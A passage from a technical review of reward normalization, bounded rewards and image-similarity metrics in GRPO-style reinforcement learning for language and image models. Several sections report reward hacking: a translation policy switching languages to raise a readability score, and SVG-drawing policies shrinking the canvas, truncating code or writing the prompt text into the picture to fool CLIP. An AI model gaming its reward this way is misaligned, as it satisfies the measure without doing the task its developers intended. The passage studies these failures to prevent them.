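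Dividing the scores by $\sigma$ also changes the balance between the reward and the drift penalty from prompt to prompt. If the penalty is in the loss, the division has the same effect on that balance as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$. With $\beta=0.04$, the penalty coefficient relative to the raw scores is 0.0045 for the widely spaced group and 0.000045 for the narrow one. The penalty therefore limits drift least on prompts where the scores hardly differ.

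Enlarging small differences in reward is useful if they are real. Razin and colleagues built a compressed reward that ranked every pair correctly, but training with it was slow. Dividing by the standard deviation would restore much of the size those differences had lost. But if the differences are mostly noise, the group produces a full-size update in a largely random direction.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe this with a simple model. The score of output $i$ is its true quality plus noise, $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, and the noise has variance $\tau^2$. If the noise is independent of quality, the variances add up, so the group's variance is about $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. Normalized advantages always have a variance of 1, and the share of it that comes from true differences is

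$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.$$

Suppose the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.01. True differences in quality then make up 99% of the reward variance in a group whose true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1% in a group where that standard deviation is 0.001. Dividing by each group's standard deviation does not change these shares, only how much each group counts. In a batch with equal numbers of both kinds of group, true differences make up 50% of the variance of the advantages with the division and 98% without it.

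### Groups of near-identical images

Image generators can easily produce groups of images whose rewards differ very little. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on groups of eight images that all started from the same random noise. The reward models gave the images tightly clustered scores, and GRPO turned the gaps between them into large advantages, which the paper calls *illusory advantage*. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became badly over-saturated around step 160. With UnifiedReward, which spread its scores more widely, the images deteriorated later.

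The update from a group of near-identical images is no larger than usual. The paper argues that the gradient grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$, but the centred scores shrink along with $\sigma$. The harm comes from the update's direction. Suppose a reward model scores dark images slightly higher. In a group of eight, that bias hardly matters when one image is much better than the rest, but it determines the whole update when all eight are equally good. Because the same bias recurs in every group, the updates add up instead of cancelling out.

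As a remedy, Wang and colleagues have a judge model compare every pair of images in a group. The reward for image $i$ is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[\,i\text{ beats }j\,].$$

On UniGenBench, which tests how well images follow their prompts, the generator scored 61.30 before training, 63.62 after training on UnifiedReward scores and 69.46 after training on win rates. Randomly reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the last score only to 67.92. Scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3.

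Most of the gain came from changing the judge. Converting the UnifiedReward scores into win rates alone gave 64.32, so the conversion accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points. It did visibly reduce the drift toward dark images, though illusory advantage is a doubtful explanation for that. If a judge's preferences are consistent, eight images always get win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however similar they are. GRPO turns these into advantages between −1.53 and +1.53, so near-identical images still produce full-size updates. The conversion may help because it spaces the rewards evenly, which prevents a single overrated image from getting an advantage of 2.65, the maximum in a group of eight.

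Win rates also make progress harder to track. The average win rate in a group is always one half, so training can't raise it (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*). A developer needs another measure to tell whether the policy is improving.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, change the advantages instead of the reward. They raise the distance of each score from the group mean, $\Delta$, to a power greater than one and keep its sign:

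$$A=\mathrm{sign}(\Delta)\,|\Delta|^{1+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, a score three times as far from the mean gets nine times the weight. The method then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that groups with tiny differences still produce small updates.

On GenEval, which checks things like the number and colour of objects, FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.66 before training, 0.54 after ordinary GRPO-style training and 0.67 with the new advantages. The smaller generator SD1.4 improved with both methods, from 0.42 to 0.51 and 0.53 respectively. On a test with long prompts, both methods lowered FLUX.1 Dev's score, from 69.22 to 65.72 and 68.32 respectively. For the stronger generator, the new method mainly limited the damage from training. The comparison changes the power and the divisor together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Using the power also assumes that large differences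 are more trustworthy than small ones, which is reasonable for random noise but dangerous if the reward is occasionally wrong by an extreme amount.

### Should GRPO keep the division?

The best-known argument against dividing by the group's standard deviation concerns pass/fail rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division gives questions unequal weights depending on their difficulty. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), uses only the score minus the group mean and also removes a bias related to answer length.

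*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains the difficulty bias by saying that prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true only of the few answers that differ from the rest. If seven answers are right and one is wrong, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, but each right answer has only +0.38. The average absolute advantage is 0.66, compared with 1 for an even split.

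Dividing by $\sigma$ gives more weight to prompts that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, but they still count for less than evenly split ones. Bay and Yearick's formula weights a group by $\sigma$ with the division and by $\sigma^2$ without it, so a 7–1 group counts 66% as much as an evenly split one in the first case and 44% as much in the second.

The difference in practice can be small. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the factor $1/\sigma$ over five training runs with groups of eight, leaving out groups with equal scores. The factor averaged 2.84 on prompts labelled unlearnable and 2.43 on easy ones, a gap of 17%. With pass/fail rewards and groups of this size, it can only range from 2 to 3.02. The case for dropping the division by $\sigma$ is stronger with graded rewards, where the factor has no upper limit.

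An experiment by Li and colleagues fits this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with scores from a reward model. Dropping the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.74% to 52.57%. On creative-writing prompts from ArenaHard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. On maths problems with pass/fail rewards, dropping the division made little difference. They attribute this contrast to noise in the reward model's scores. But dropping the division also changes the size of the updates and their balance with the drift penalty, which could explain part of the gain.

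Other evidence against the division comes from narrower tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally lowered final performance on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing it raised scores for faithful expression of uncertainty by an average of 0.06.

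The main argument for keeping the division is that it makes training independent of the reward's units. Sun and colleagues point out that without it, a large scale can make gradients explode and a small one can make learning inefficient. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch solves this problem without inflating individual groups.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, adding a correctness reward between −3 and 3 to a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, 76.33% of its outputs had the right format. Without the division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, an average of 0% did over five runs, while accuracy fell only from 30.18% to 29.26%. This is probably because when all the outputs in a group are equally correct, their rewards differ only by format. The division enlarges these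 small differences, but without it, groups with large differences in correctness dominate the batch.

### Limiting extreme scores

A single extreme score can dominate a group's advantages. With scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 100, the mean is 16, so GRPO lowers the probability of the second-best output as well as the worst. Their advantages, −0.28 and −0.47 respectively, are also much closer together than without the outlier. If the score of 100 is an error, the update does little except make the wrongly scored output more likely.

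Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a bounded reward called Preference As Reward (PAR):

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})}},$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This function, a *sigmoid*, is the one that reward models commonly use in training to convert a difference in scores into a probability of preference. PAR is therefore the reward model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. Improving the difference from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, but improving it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. The policy learns quickly at first and then has little to gain from chasing very high scores, where the reward model is least reliable.

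Fu and colleagues support PAR with two arguments about variance. The first is that bounded rewards limit the variance of the targets that PPO's second network predicts. This is sound, because a single score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The second is a proof that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradient estimate. But the proof compares the sigmoid only with rewards that have the same average for each output, such as a random 1 or 0 drawn with the sigmoid's probability, and replacing a random reward with its average always reduces noise. The raw score has a different average, so the proof doesn't show that PAR is better than the raw score.

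The group trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

| Treatment of the score | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 70.48 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.00 | 70.55 |
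| Running mean subtracted, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03 | 69.88 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 66.98 | 68.95 |
| PAR | 70.81 | 69.43 |

PAR prevented the collapse but didn't raise the peak, so a developer who stopped the untreated run at the right moment would have done just as well. PAR gives the developer a longer period in which to stop safely. It stayed stable during a second pass, while the minimum–maximum method deteriorated, but Fu and colleagues accept that sufficiently long training leads to reward hacking even with PAR.

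Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. In another test, a fixed ceiling reduced hacking, and so did a drift penalty ten times as strong. The minimum–maximum method is linear, so with PPO it acts largely like a smaller reward scale, which makes the drift penalty relatively stronger. Part of the benefit of bounded rewards may therefore come from slowing the policy's drift.

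With GRPO, the policy didn't hack the reward in this setting even without PAR, and adding PAR improved results only slightly late in training. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it would undo much of PAR's slowing effect. For example, if four answers beat the reference by 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 points, their PAR rewards lie between 0.982 and 0.996, but GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.53, −0.20, +0.62 and +1.11.

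### When errors have heavy tails

The protection a drift penalty gives depends on how rare extreme reward errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as their size grows, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any more useful than the starting model. With light-tailed errors, the best policies under a weak enough penalty become arbitrarily useful.

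A calculation shows why. Suppose the probability that the starting model's output scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$, and that the very high scores are errors. One output in a trillion then scores above a million. A policy that produces such outputs 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 1,000 in average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about

$$0.001\times\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}\approx 0.02.$$

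The penalty is negligible next to the gain, although 99.9% of the outputs are no better than before. If the probability of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, moving 0.1% of the probability to such outputs would raise the average score by about $0.001t$ and the divergence by about $0.001(t-7)$. The divergence then grows with the gain, so the penalty can limit how far the policy shifts toward such outputs.

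Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring outputs and found that the reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors. They warn that future rewards may differ, since heavy tails are common in real-world data. A bounded reward rules out this failure because no score can exceed the bound, but it doesn't correct errors within the bounds. The theorem also concerns which policies exist, rather than which ones training finds. A policy gradient can't reinforce a one-in-a-trillion output until the policy has sampled it.

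### Adding several rewards

When a developer adds rewards together, the one with the largest spread has the most influence on how responses rank. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that for independent rewards and large groups, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.5, their correlations are 0.02 and 0.9998, so the first has almost no effect on training. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation doesn't help, because it scales both rewards by the same factor.

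MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group before summing them, which gives both rewards a correlation of 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues tested it on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they used ordinary GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, the model increasingly produced text that wasn't Chinese, because this raised the readability score. The table shows how often this happened, with and without an added penalty for answering in the wrong language.

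| Wrong-language penalty | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% | 5.6% |
| Added | 14.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

With the penalty, a language-model judge preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO's, so correcting the reward removed most of MO-GRPO's advantage. Fixed scales, estimated once before training, also prevented the hacking on English-to-Japanese translation and worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within every group.

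Equal influence isn't always desirable either. In an instruction-following test, one reward favoured long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. With MO-GRPO, neither score moved much from its starting value. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but training achieved little. They list the equal weights as a limitation, because safety may matter more than style and some reward models are less reliable than others. Normalizing each reward separately can also bring back the noise problem. It raises the 0.01-standard-deviation reward's share of the combined variance from 0.04% to 50%, even if that reward is mostly noise.

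Liu and colleagues give a different reason to normalize rewards separately. With two outputs and two pass/fail rewards, GRPO gives the better output the same advantage whether it passes one more test than the other or two more. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results and then normalizes over the whole batch, so passing two more tests counts twice as much as passing one more. *APE* (2026), which rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) have since adopted it.

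GDPO mostly outperforms GRPO, but by varying amounts. On the tool-calling task, accuracy was 32.81% with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO. Another task was to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with GRPO on two of the five maths benchmarks.

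Even with equal scales, the easier reward can dominate. In the maths runs, both methods reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness declined at first. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

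Multiplying rewards avoids the problem of relative scale, since doubling either factor doubles the product. Li and colleagues multiply a quality score by a diversity score, which is higher for answers that differ from the rest of the group. This gave a win rate of 55.15% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 53.17% for adding the two scores after normalizing them. The two methods did about equally well on creative writing.

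GRPO weakens diversity rewards because each output's reward depends on the rest of its group. In a group of two, different answers earn the same diversity bonus, so subtracting the group mean removes it. Gao and colleagues prove that for bonuses based on pairwise differences, GRPO keeps only a fraction $(G-2)/(2(G-1))$ of the intended weight, where $G$ is the group size. This is zero in groups of two and 43% in groups of eight. They trained a model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions. With two samples per question, GRPO increased the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the policy converged on the majority answer. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward reduced the error to 0.08.

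## Pixel metrics and perceptual metrics as rewards

In some tasks the policy must reproduce a target image, so the reward can be a *full-reference metric*, which measures how closely the output matches the target. Such a metric needs no new human labels, and its scores vary by degree, so ties are rare. But each metric misses some visible differences between images and gives too much weight to others that hardly matter, and both faults affect what the policy learns.

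### What the metrics compute

The simplest metric is the *mean squared error* (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2.$$

The *mean absolute error* (MAE) averages the sizes of the differences without squaring them.

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in both images. For each pair of windows it computes

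$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the division stable. Identical windows score 1, and the score falls if the brightness, contrast or pattern differs. A common variant, MS-SSIM, compares the images at several resolutions.

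*LPIPS* (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) feeds both images to a neural network trained to recognize objects and measures the distance between the network's internal responses to them. It weights each response using human judgments of similarity. *DISTS* uses similar responses but is less sensitive to changes of texture, such as one patch of grass in place of another.

CLIP and DINO are networks that summarize a whole image as a list of numbers. CLIP learned to do this by matching images with captions, and DINO learned from images alone. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists $f(x)$ and $f(y)$:

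$$\cos\big(f(x),f(y)\big)=\frac{f(x)\cdot f(y)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(y)\|}.$$

*DreamSim* combines features from networks of both kinds and adjusts them to fit human judgments.

### A line in the wrong place

Suppose the target is a white image of 100 by 100 pixels with a black vertical line one pixel wide. Leaving the line out makes 100 pixels wrong. Drawing it one pixel too far to the right makes 200 wrong, because the column that should be black is white and the column next to it is black. Drawing it 40 pixels off also makes 200 wrong.

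MSE is smooth in brightness, since a line in the right place scores steadily better as it gets darker. But it is flat in position except at the correct column, so a near miss scores the same as a large one. It is also misleading, because leaving the line out scores better than drawing it in almost the right place. If a policy hits the correct column with probability $p$, drawing the line has an expected error of $200(1-p)$ pixels, compared with 100 for a blank page. Training therefore discourages the line until the policy places it correctly more than half the time.

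Blurring both images before comparing them restores a slope in the error. If an even blur spreads each line over 13 pixels, two lines less than 13 pixels apart overlap, and the error falls as they get closer because they overlap more. The table gives the squared error relative to the error from leaving the line out.

| Drawing | Without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Line left out | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
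| 1 pixel off | 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 pixels off | 2 | 0.46 |
| 6 pixels off | 2 | 0.92 |
| 13 pixels off | 2 | 2 |
| 40 pixels off | 2 | 2 |

With the blur, a line up to six pixels from its correct position scores better than no line. A wider blur would extend this range but make fine detail count for less.

Even without a blur, the MSE of a filled shape increases gradually as the shape moves away from its target, as long as the two overlap. Moving a black square 20 pixels wide sideways by $d$ pixels makes $40d$ pixels wrong, until the square no longer overlaps its target. MSE is therefore a better guide for drawings made of large patches of colour than for line drawings.

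### Metrics that give bad images good scores

Unlike pixel metrics, perceptual metrics can give many different images a perfect score, including some that may look terrible, because they discard information that people supposedly don't notice.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of image quality metrics as optimization targets in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. They started from either random noise or a heavily compressed copy of a photograph and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to improve the image's score against the original. The score improved greatly for all 17 metrics. Optimizing MS-SSIM, DISTS and a few others recovered the original photograph, but many of the rest produced images that looked worse than the compressed copy.

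The successful metrics gave a perfect score only to an exact copy. One of the failures, GTI-CNN, used a network built to ignore small geometric changes, and in doing so discarded much of the information that determines how an image looks. Another metric, GMSD, measures how unevenly errors spread over an image, so a severe but uniform distortion can get a perfect score.

The group then trained 44 neural networks, one for each combination of 11 metrics and four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and compressing images. If the training worked, each network should score best on the metric used to train it, and 43 of them did. Twenty-five people then compared pairs of the resulting images, with the original shown alongside.

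Training with LPIPS or DISTS gave the best images on every task except denoising, where MAE and MS-SSIM did best. Many metrics designed to reflect human vision did worse than MAE. MS-SSIM predicts human ratings of distorted images far better than MAE does, but training with it was not significantly better on any task.

A metric's accuracy on existing images poorly predicted how well it worked as a training objective. On TID2013, a standard collection of rated images, VSI had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human ratings of colour images, compared with 0.67 for LPIPS. Yet training with VSI produced visible ringing around edges, while LPIPS was one of the two best objectives overall. The rated images contain distortions such as blur and added noise, whereas training creates new distortions that score well on the metric being optimised.

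The type of distortion depended on what the metric measured. Metrics that rely heavily on local changes in brightness, including VSI, led to ringing. VIF led to exaggerated contrast, and MAE and MS-SSIM led to blur. Training a network on squared error encourages blur for a similar reason. If the input doesn't show which of several columns contains a line, drawing a faint line in each of them minimizes the expected error. Blur is less harmful than the artefacts that some of the more elaborate metrics encouraged.

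Later researchers attacked LPIPS by following its gradient to find image changes that people couldn't notice but that greatly altered its score. Some robust versions of LPIPS average the score over random transformations of the images, and others train the network on such attacks. A third approach limits how fast the network's responses can change, which guarantees that a tiny change in the image can't change the score much. A smooth metric can still be hacked, though, because this guarantee doesn't rule out a large, ugly change that the metric fails to penalize, which was the problem in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

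### Rough landscapes and wrong scores

A metric could fail as an objective because its landscape is so rough that the optimizer gets stuck, or because the optimizer may find images that the metric misjudges. *HoOPOE* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined both possibilities for holographic displays. These displays shape laser light with a panel of tiny adjustable elements, which an optimizer sets so that the simulated image resembles a target. Interference leaves a grainy pattern called speckle.

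One of the metrics they tested was CVVDP, a detailed model of human sensitivity to contrast and colour. Its loss landscape had many local minima, and different starting points led to different ones, but their losses were similarly low, so getting stuck in one did little harm. The main problem was that CVVDP gave excellent scores to visibly poor images. In one comparison, it scored an image made with CVVDP more than one unit above a better-looking image. A difference of one unit means that about 75% of people should prefer the higher-scoring image.

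Policy-gradient methods don't use the metric's gradient, so a rough metric causes them fewer problems. But if the metric scores an image wrongly, the reward is wrong whatever the training method.

The HoOPOE metric is much simpler than CVVDP. It splits images into colour channels and bands of coarse and fine detail, then computes a weighted sum of the squared errors in each band, using 12 weights. For video, it also weights three bands of flicker. If every band has a weight above zero, only an exact copy gets a perfect score. The metrics that succeeded in the recovery test also had this property. Adding more detailed models of human vision made the results worse.

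To choose the 12 weights, Chen and colleagues ran 1,300 trials and scored the finished holograms with CVVDP, the metric that had failed as a direct objective. They argue that an optimizer that controls millions of pixels can find images that CVVDP scores too highly, while one that can change only 12 weights has far fewer ways to do so. How safe a metric is to optimize therefore depends on how much freedom the optimizer has.

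In a study with 12 participants, people preferred HoOPOE's images to those from the next best objective 68% of the time on average. HoOPOE optimized all eight frames of each video together, while the other objectives optimized them separately, which may explain part of its lead. HoOPOE also came first in a second study, which used single frames. Neither study directly tested CVVDP as an objective, because the group had already dropped it for alternatives that worked better.

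### Rewarding a model for its drawings

A policy that writes drawing code has less freedom than an optimizer that controls every pixel. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to turn images into SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes, lines and colours. A *renderer* converts the code into pixels, which a metric can compare with the target image.

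The models first learned from 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG files. Reinforcement learning then ran for 500 steps, each with 32 images and 64 drawings per image. It used GRPO without division by the standard deviation and without a drift penalty.

The pixel reward first rescales both images to a mean of zero and a variance of one:

$$R_{\text{img}}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(1-\frac1N\big\|I_{\text{in}}^{\text{norm}}-I_{\text{pred}}^{\text{norm}}\big\|^2,\,-1,\,1\Big).$$

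Each rescaled image has an average squared value of one, so expanding the square shows that the expression inside the clip equals $2\rho-1$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two images' pixel values. A copy with half the contrast therefore gets the same reward as a perfect copy, 1. The reward ignores some visible differences even though it is computed from pixels. If the target contains only a thin line, a misplaced line has a correlation of about −0.01 with the target and gets the minimum reward of −1, whether it is one pixel off or 40.

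A second reward addresses this problem by comparing outlines. It extracts the edges from both images with the Canny edge detector, thickens them slightly and blurs them over a 13-pixel window before comparing them. Near misses earn partial credit, as in the blurred-line example, but edges more than roughly 15 pixels apart still don't overlap.

For perceptual similarity, the group used DreamSim on the full images and on their edges. The formula in the paper is $R_{\text{sim}}=1-2\,\mathrm{sim}$, which makes sense only if $\mathrm{sim}$ is a distance. If it were a similarity, identical images would earn the lowest reward. A final term discourages long code:

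$$R_{\text{len}}=1-\Big(\frac{\max(0,\;L_{\text{pred}}-L_{\text{gt}}/2)}{L_{\text{gt}}}\Big)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ and $L_{\text{gt}}$ are the lengths of the policy's code and the original file. Code as long as the original earns 0.75, code half as long or shorter earns 1, and code one and a half times as long earns 0. The total reward is a weighted sum.

Reinforcement learning reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's MSE on a test set of complex images from 8.60 to 4.01 and its LPIPS distance from 16.58 to 9.74. The model's code had been about 2,800 tokens longer than the originals on average, and this excess fell to 248 tokens.

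### Pixel rewards against perceptual rewards

Rodriguez and colleagues compared the rewards by training the 3-billion-parameter model with different combinations of them and reporting the best scores from each run. Lower is better for MSE and LPIPS, and higher is better for SSIM and DINO.

| Reward | MSE | LPIPS | SSIM | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.48 | 17.44 | 78.40 | 92.60 |
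| Pixels | 4.77 | 10.90 | 88.25 | 95.85 |
| Blurred edges | 4.60 | 10.95 | 88.30 | 95.60 |
| Pixels and blurred edges | 4.50 | 10.95 | 88.25 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 11.30 | 87.90 | 95.90 |
| DreamSim on edges | 4.85 | 11.35 | 87.90 | 96.00 |
| DreamSim on edges, blurred edges, length | 4.75 | 10.80 | 88.30 | 96.00 |
| All | 4.55 | 10.75 | 88.45 | 96.00 |

The paper concludes that models trained on pixel rewards reproduce images precisely but capture their meaning less well, and that training on DreamSim has the opposite effect. In the learning curves, learning levelled off early with DreamSim alone, while combining it with pixel rewards sped up learning. The full mixture did best on SSIM and LPIPS, tied for best on DINO and came second on MSE.

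These differences are small, though. Each reward produced most of the improvement, and the choice of reward changed the DINO score by at most 0.40 points. The paper gives no error bars. The baseline MSE is also uncertain, because the main results list a different value, 9.48, for what seems to be the same model, with identical scores on the other metrics.

The DINO score isn't an independent test either, because DreamSim uses DINO features. On LPIPS, which DreamSim doesn't use, the pixel reward did better than DreamSim. The evaluation may also have narrowed the gaps between the rewards, because the group's usual procedure was to generate five drawings per image and keep the one with the lowest MSE. The ablation supports mixing the rewards by default, but it doesn't show that pixel rewards alone miss much.

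Pixel and perceptual scores disagreed more on image types the models hadn't seen in training. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test set | MSE | SSIM | DINO | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 6.39 → 4.93 | 81.85 → 73.87 | 90.99 → 93.50 | 24.12 → 21.05 |
| Fonts | 7.71 → 4.73 | 88.88 → 88.11 | 91.12 → 93.73 | 10.27 → 7.36 |
| Icons | 6.16 → 7.38 | 88.34 → 81.64 | 85.22 → 90.04 | 13.37 → 12.05 |

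On the icons, both perceptual scores improved while MSE and SSIM got worse. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that most of the icons are thin black lines on a white background, so small shifts cause large pixel errors. The scores suggest that the reinforcement-trained model drew slightly misplaced lines where the earlier model had left them out or badly distorted them.

That explanation is incomplete, because SSIM also fell on the other two sets. It dropped 8 points on emoji, more than it did on icons, although emoji aren't sparse line drawings. The paper's text reports improvement on every metric for emoji and fonts, but its own figures contradict this. Without human ratings, it's unclear which of the metrics was right.

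### How the drawing policies hacked their rewards

Rodriguez and colleagues found three ways the policy raised its reward without drawing better. In the first, it set the canvas size to only 1 by 1 units. The system rendered the drawing at that size and shrank the target to match, so nearly all the detail disappeared and a poor drawing could score well. Taking the size from the target image instead solved the problem. A better metric would not have helped, because the images had lost their detail before the metric compared them.

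In the second, the code got shorter and shorter until the output became unusable. The paper attributes this to the length reward, which it says keeps rising as programs shrink below half the original length. But the formula is flat there, so a very short program earns no more length reward than one of half length. More likely, the length reward pushed the policy to half length and then did nothing to prevent further shrinking. Giving the length reward a weight of only 0.1 early in training and raising it later worked better than penalising programs below half length.

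The third appeared when the policy had to draw from a text description and the reward was the CLIP similarity between the text and the image. The policy wrote the description into the picture instead of drawing the scene, which raised the score because CLIP responds to written words as well as objects. The group removed text elements before rendering and added a vision-language model as a judge. Writing code limited which images the policy could produce, but it also let the policy control the canvas and the text, and ordinary image metrics don't guard against manipulation of either.

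### Scoring unfinished drawings

A single score for a finished drawing doesn't show which parts of the code were good. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, therefore render an SVG drawing after each completed command. If $F_j$ is the similarity to the target after command $j$, the command's reward is the change it causes:

$$\Delta_j=F_j-F_{j-1}.$$

Suppose the similarity starts at −1 and becomes 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 after three commands. Their rewards are +1.2, +0.4 and −0.3, so the third command gets a penalty although the whole drawing may be one of the best in its group. Ordinary GRPO would give all three commands the same advantage.

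Each token also receives part of the rewards for later commands:

$$A_t^{\text{process}}=\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge t}\lambda^{\,b_j-t}\,\Delta_j,$$

where $b_j$ is the position of the last token of command $j$. With $\lambda=0.9$, the best setting for SVG, the credit halves about every seven tokens. The method multiplies this sum by 10 and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage.

The group trained OmniSVG, a 4-billion-parameter model, with the same normalized pixel score that Rodriguez and colleagues used. The table gives the results on a set of illustrations.

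| Training | MSE | DINO | LPIPS | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.11 | 85.48 | 22.26 | 11,300 |
| Score for the final drawing | 5.08 | 92.85 | 16.89 | 5,700 |
| Scores for each command | 2.27 | 95.89 | 12.28 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 97.48 | 9.79 | 2,500 |

Changing how the score was assigned to tokens made a much bigger difference in Kaduri and colleagues' experiment than changing the metric did in Rodriguez and colleagues' ablation. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since Kaduri and colleagues used a different model and only 16 drawings per image, and more drawings might have helped the run that scored only final drawings. But their result shows that a pixel metric can lead to large perceptual gains. Side-by-side comparisons confirmed this, with people preferring the combined method to scoring only the final drawing 74% of the time.

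Scoring each command takes about half of the training time, but with equal training time the combined method still reached an MSE of 1.22, compared with 5.08 for the final score alone. Rendering less often gave worse results on SVG. The approach also worked for TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams, with a learned similarity score in place of the pixel score. DreamSim similarity to the target rose from 80.4 to 84.2 with the final score alone, and to 86.9 with both final and per-command scores.

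### DINO similarity as a reward

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, give perceptual similarity the largest weight, because pixel error reacts too strongly to small shifts. Their model draws an image, sees the rendered result next to the target and a map of the differences, and then corrects its code once. The reward for the corrected drawing is

$$R=0.3\,e^{-3\,\mathrm{MSE}}+0.5\,s\,\mathbf 1[s\ge0.3]+0.2\,R_{\text{eff}},$$

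where $s$ is the DINO similarity and $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the reward for short code. The length reward is already at its maximum when the code is one and a half times as long as the original, so the formula doesn't push the policy toward half the original length as Rodriguez and colleagues' did.

The misplaced line has an MSE of 0.02, compared with 0.01 for a blank page, but the weights limit the resulting drop in total reward to about 0.009. An increase of 0.017 in DINO similarity would offset this. The sudden cut-off at $s=0.3$ probably has little effect once the code renders properly, because the average similarity was already about 0.7 before the model had any SVG training.

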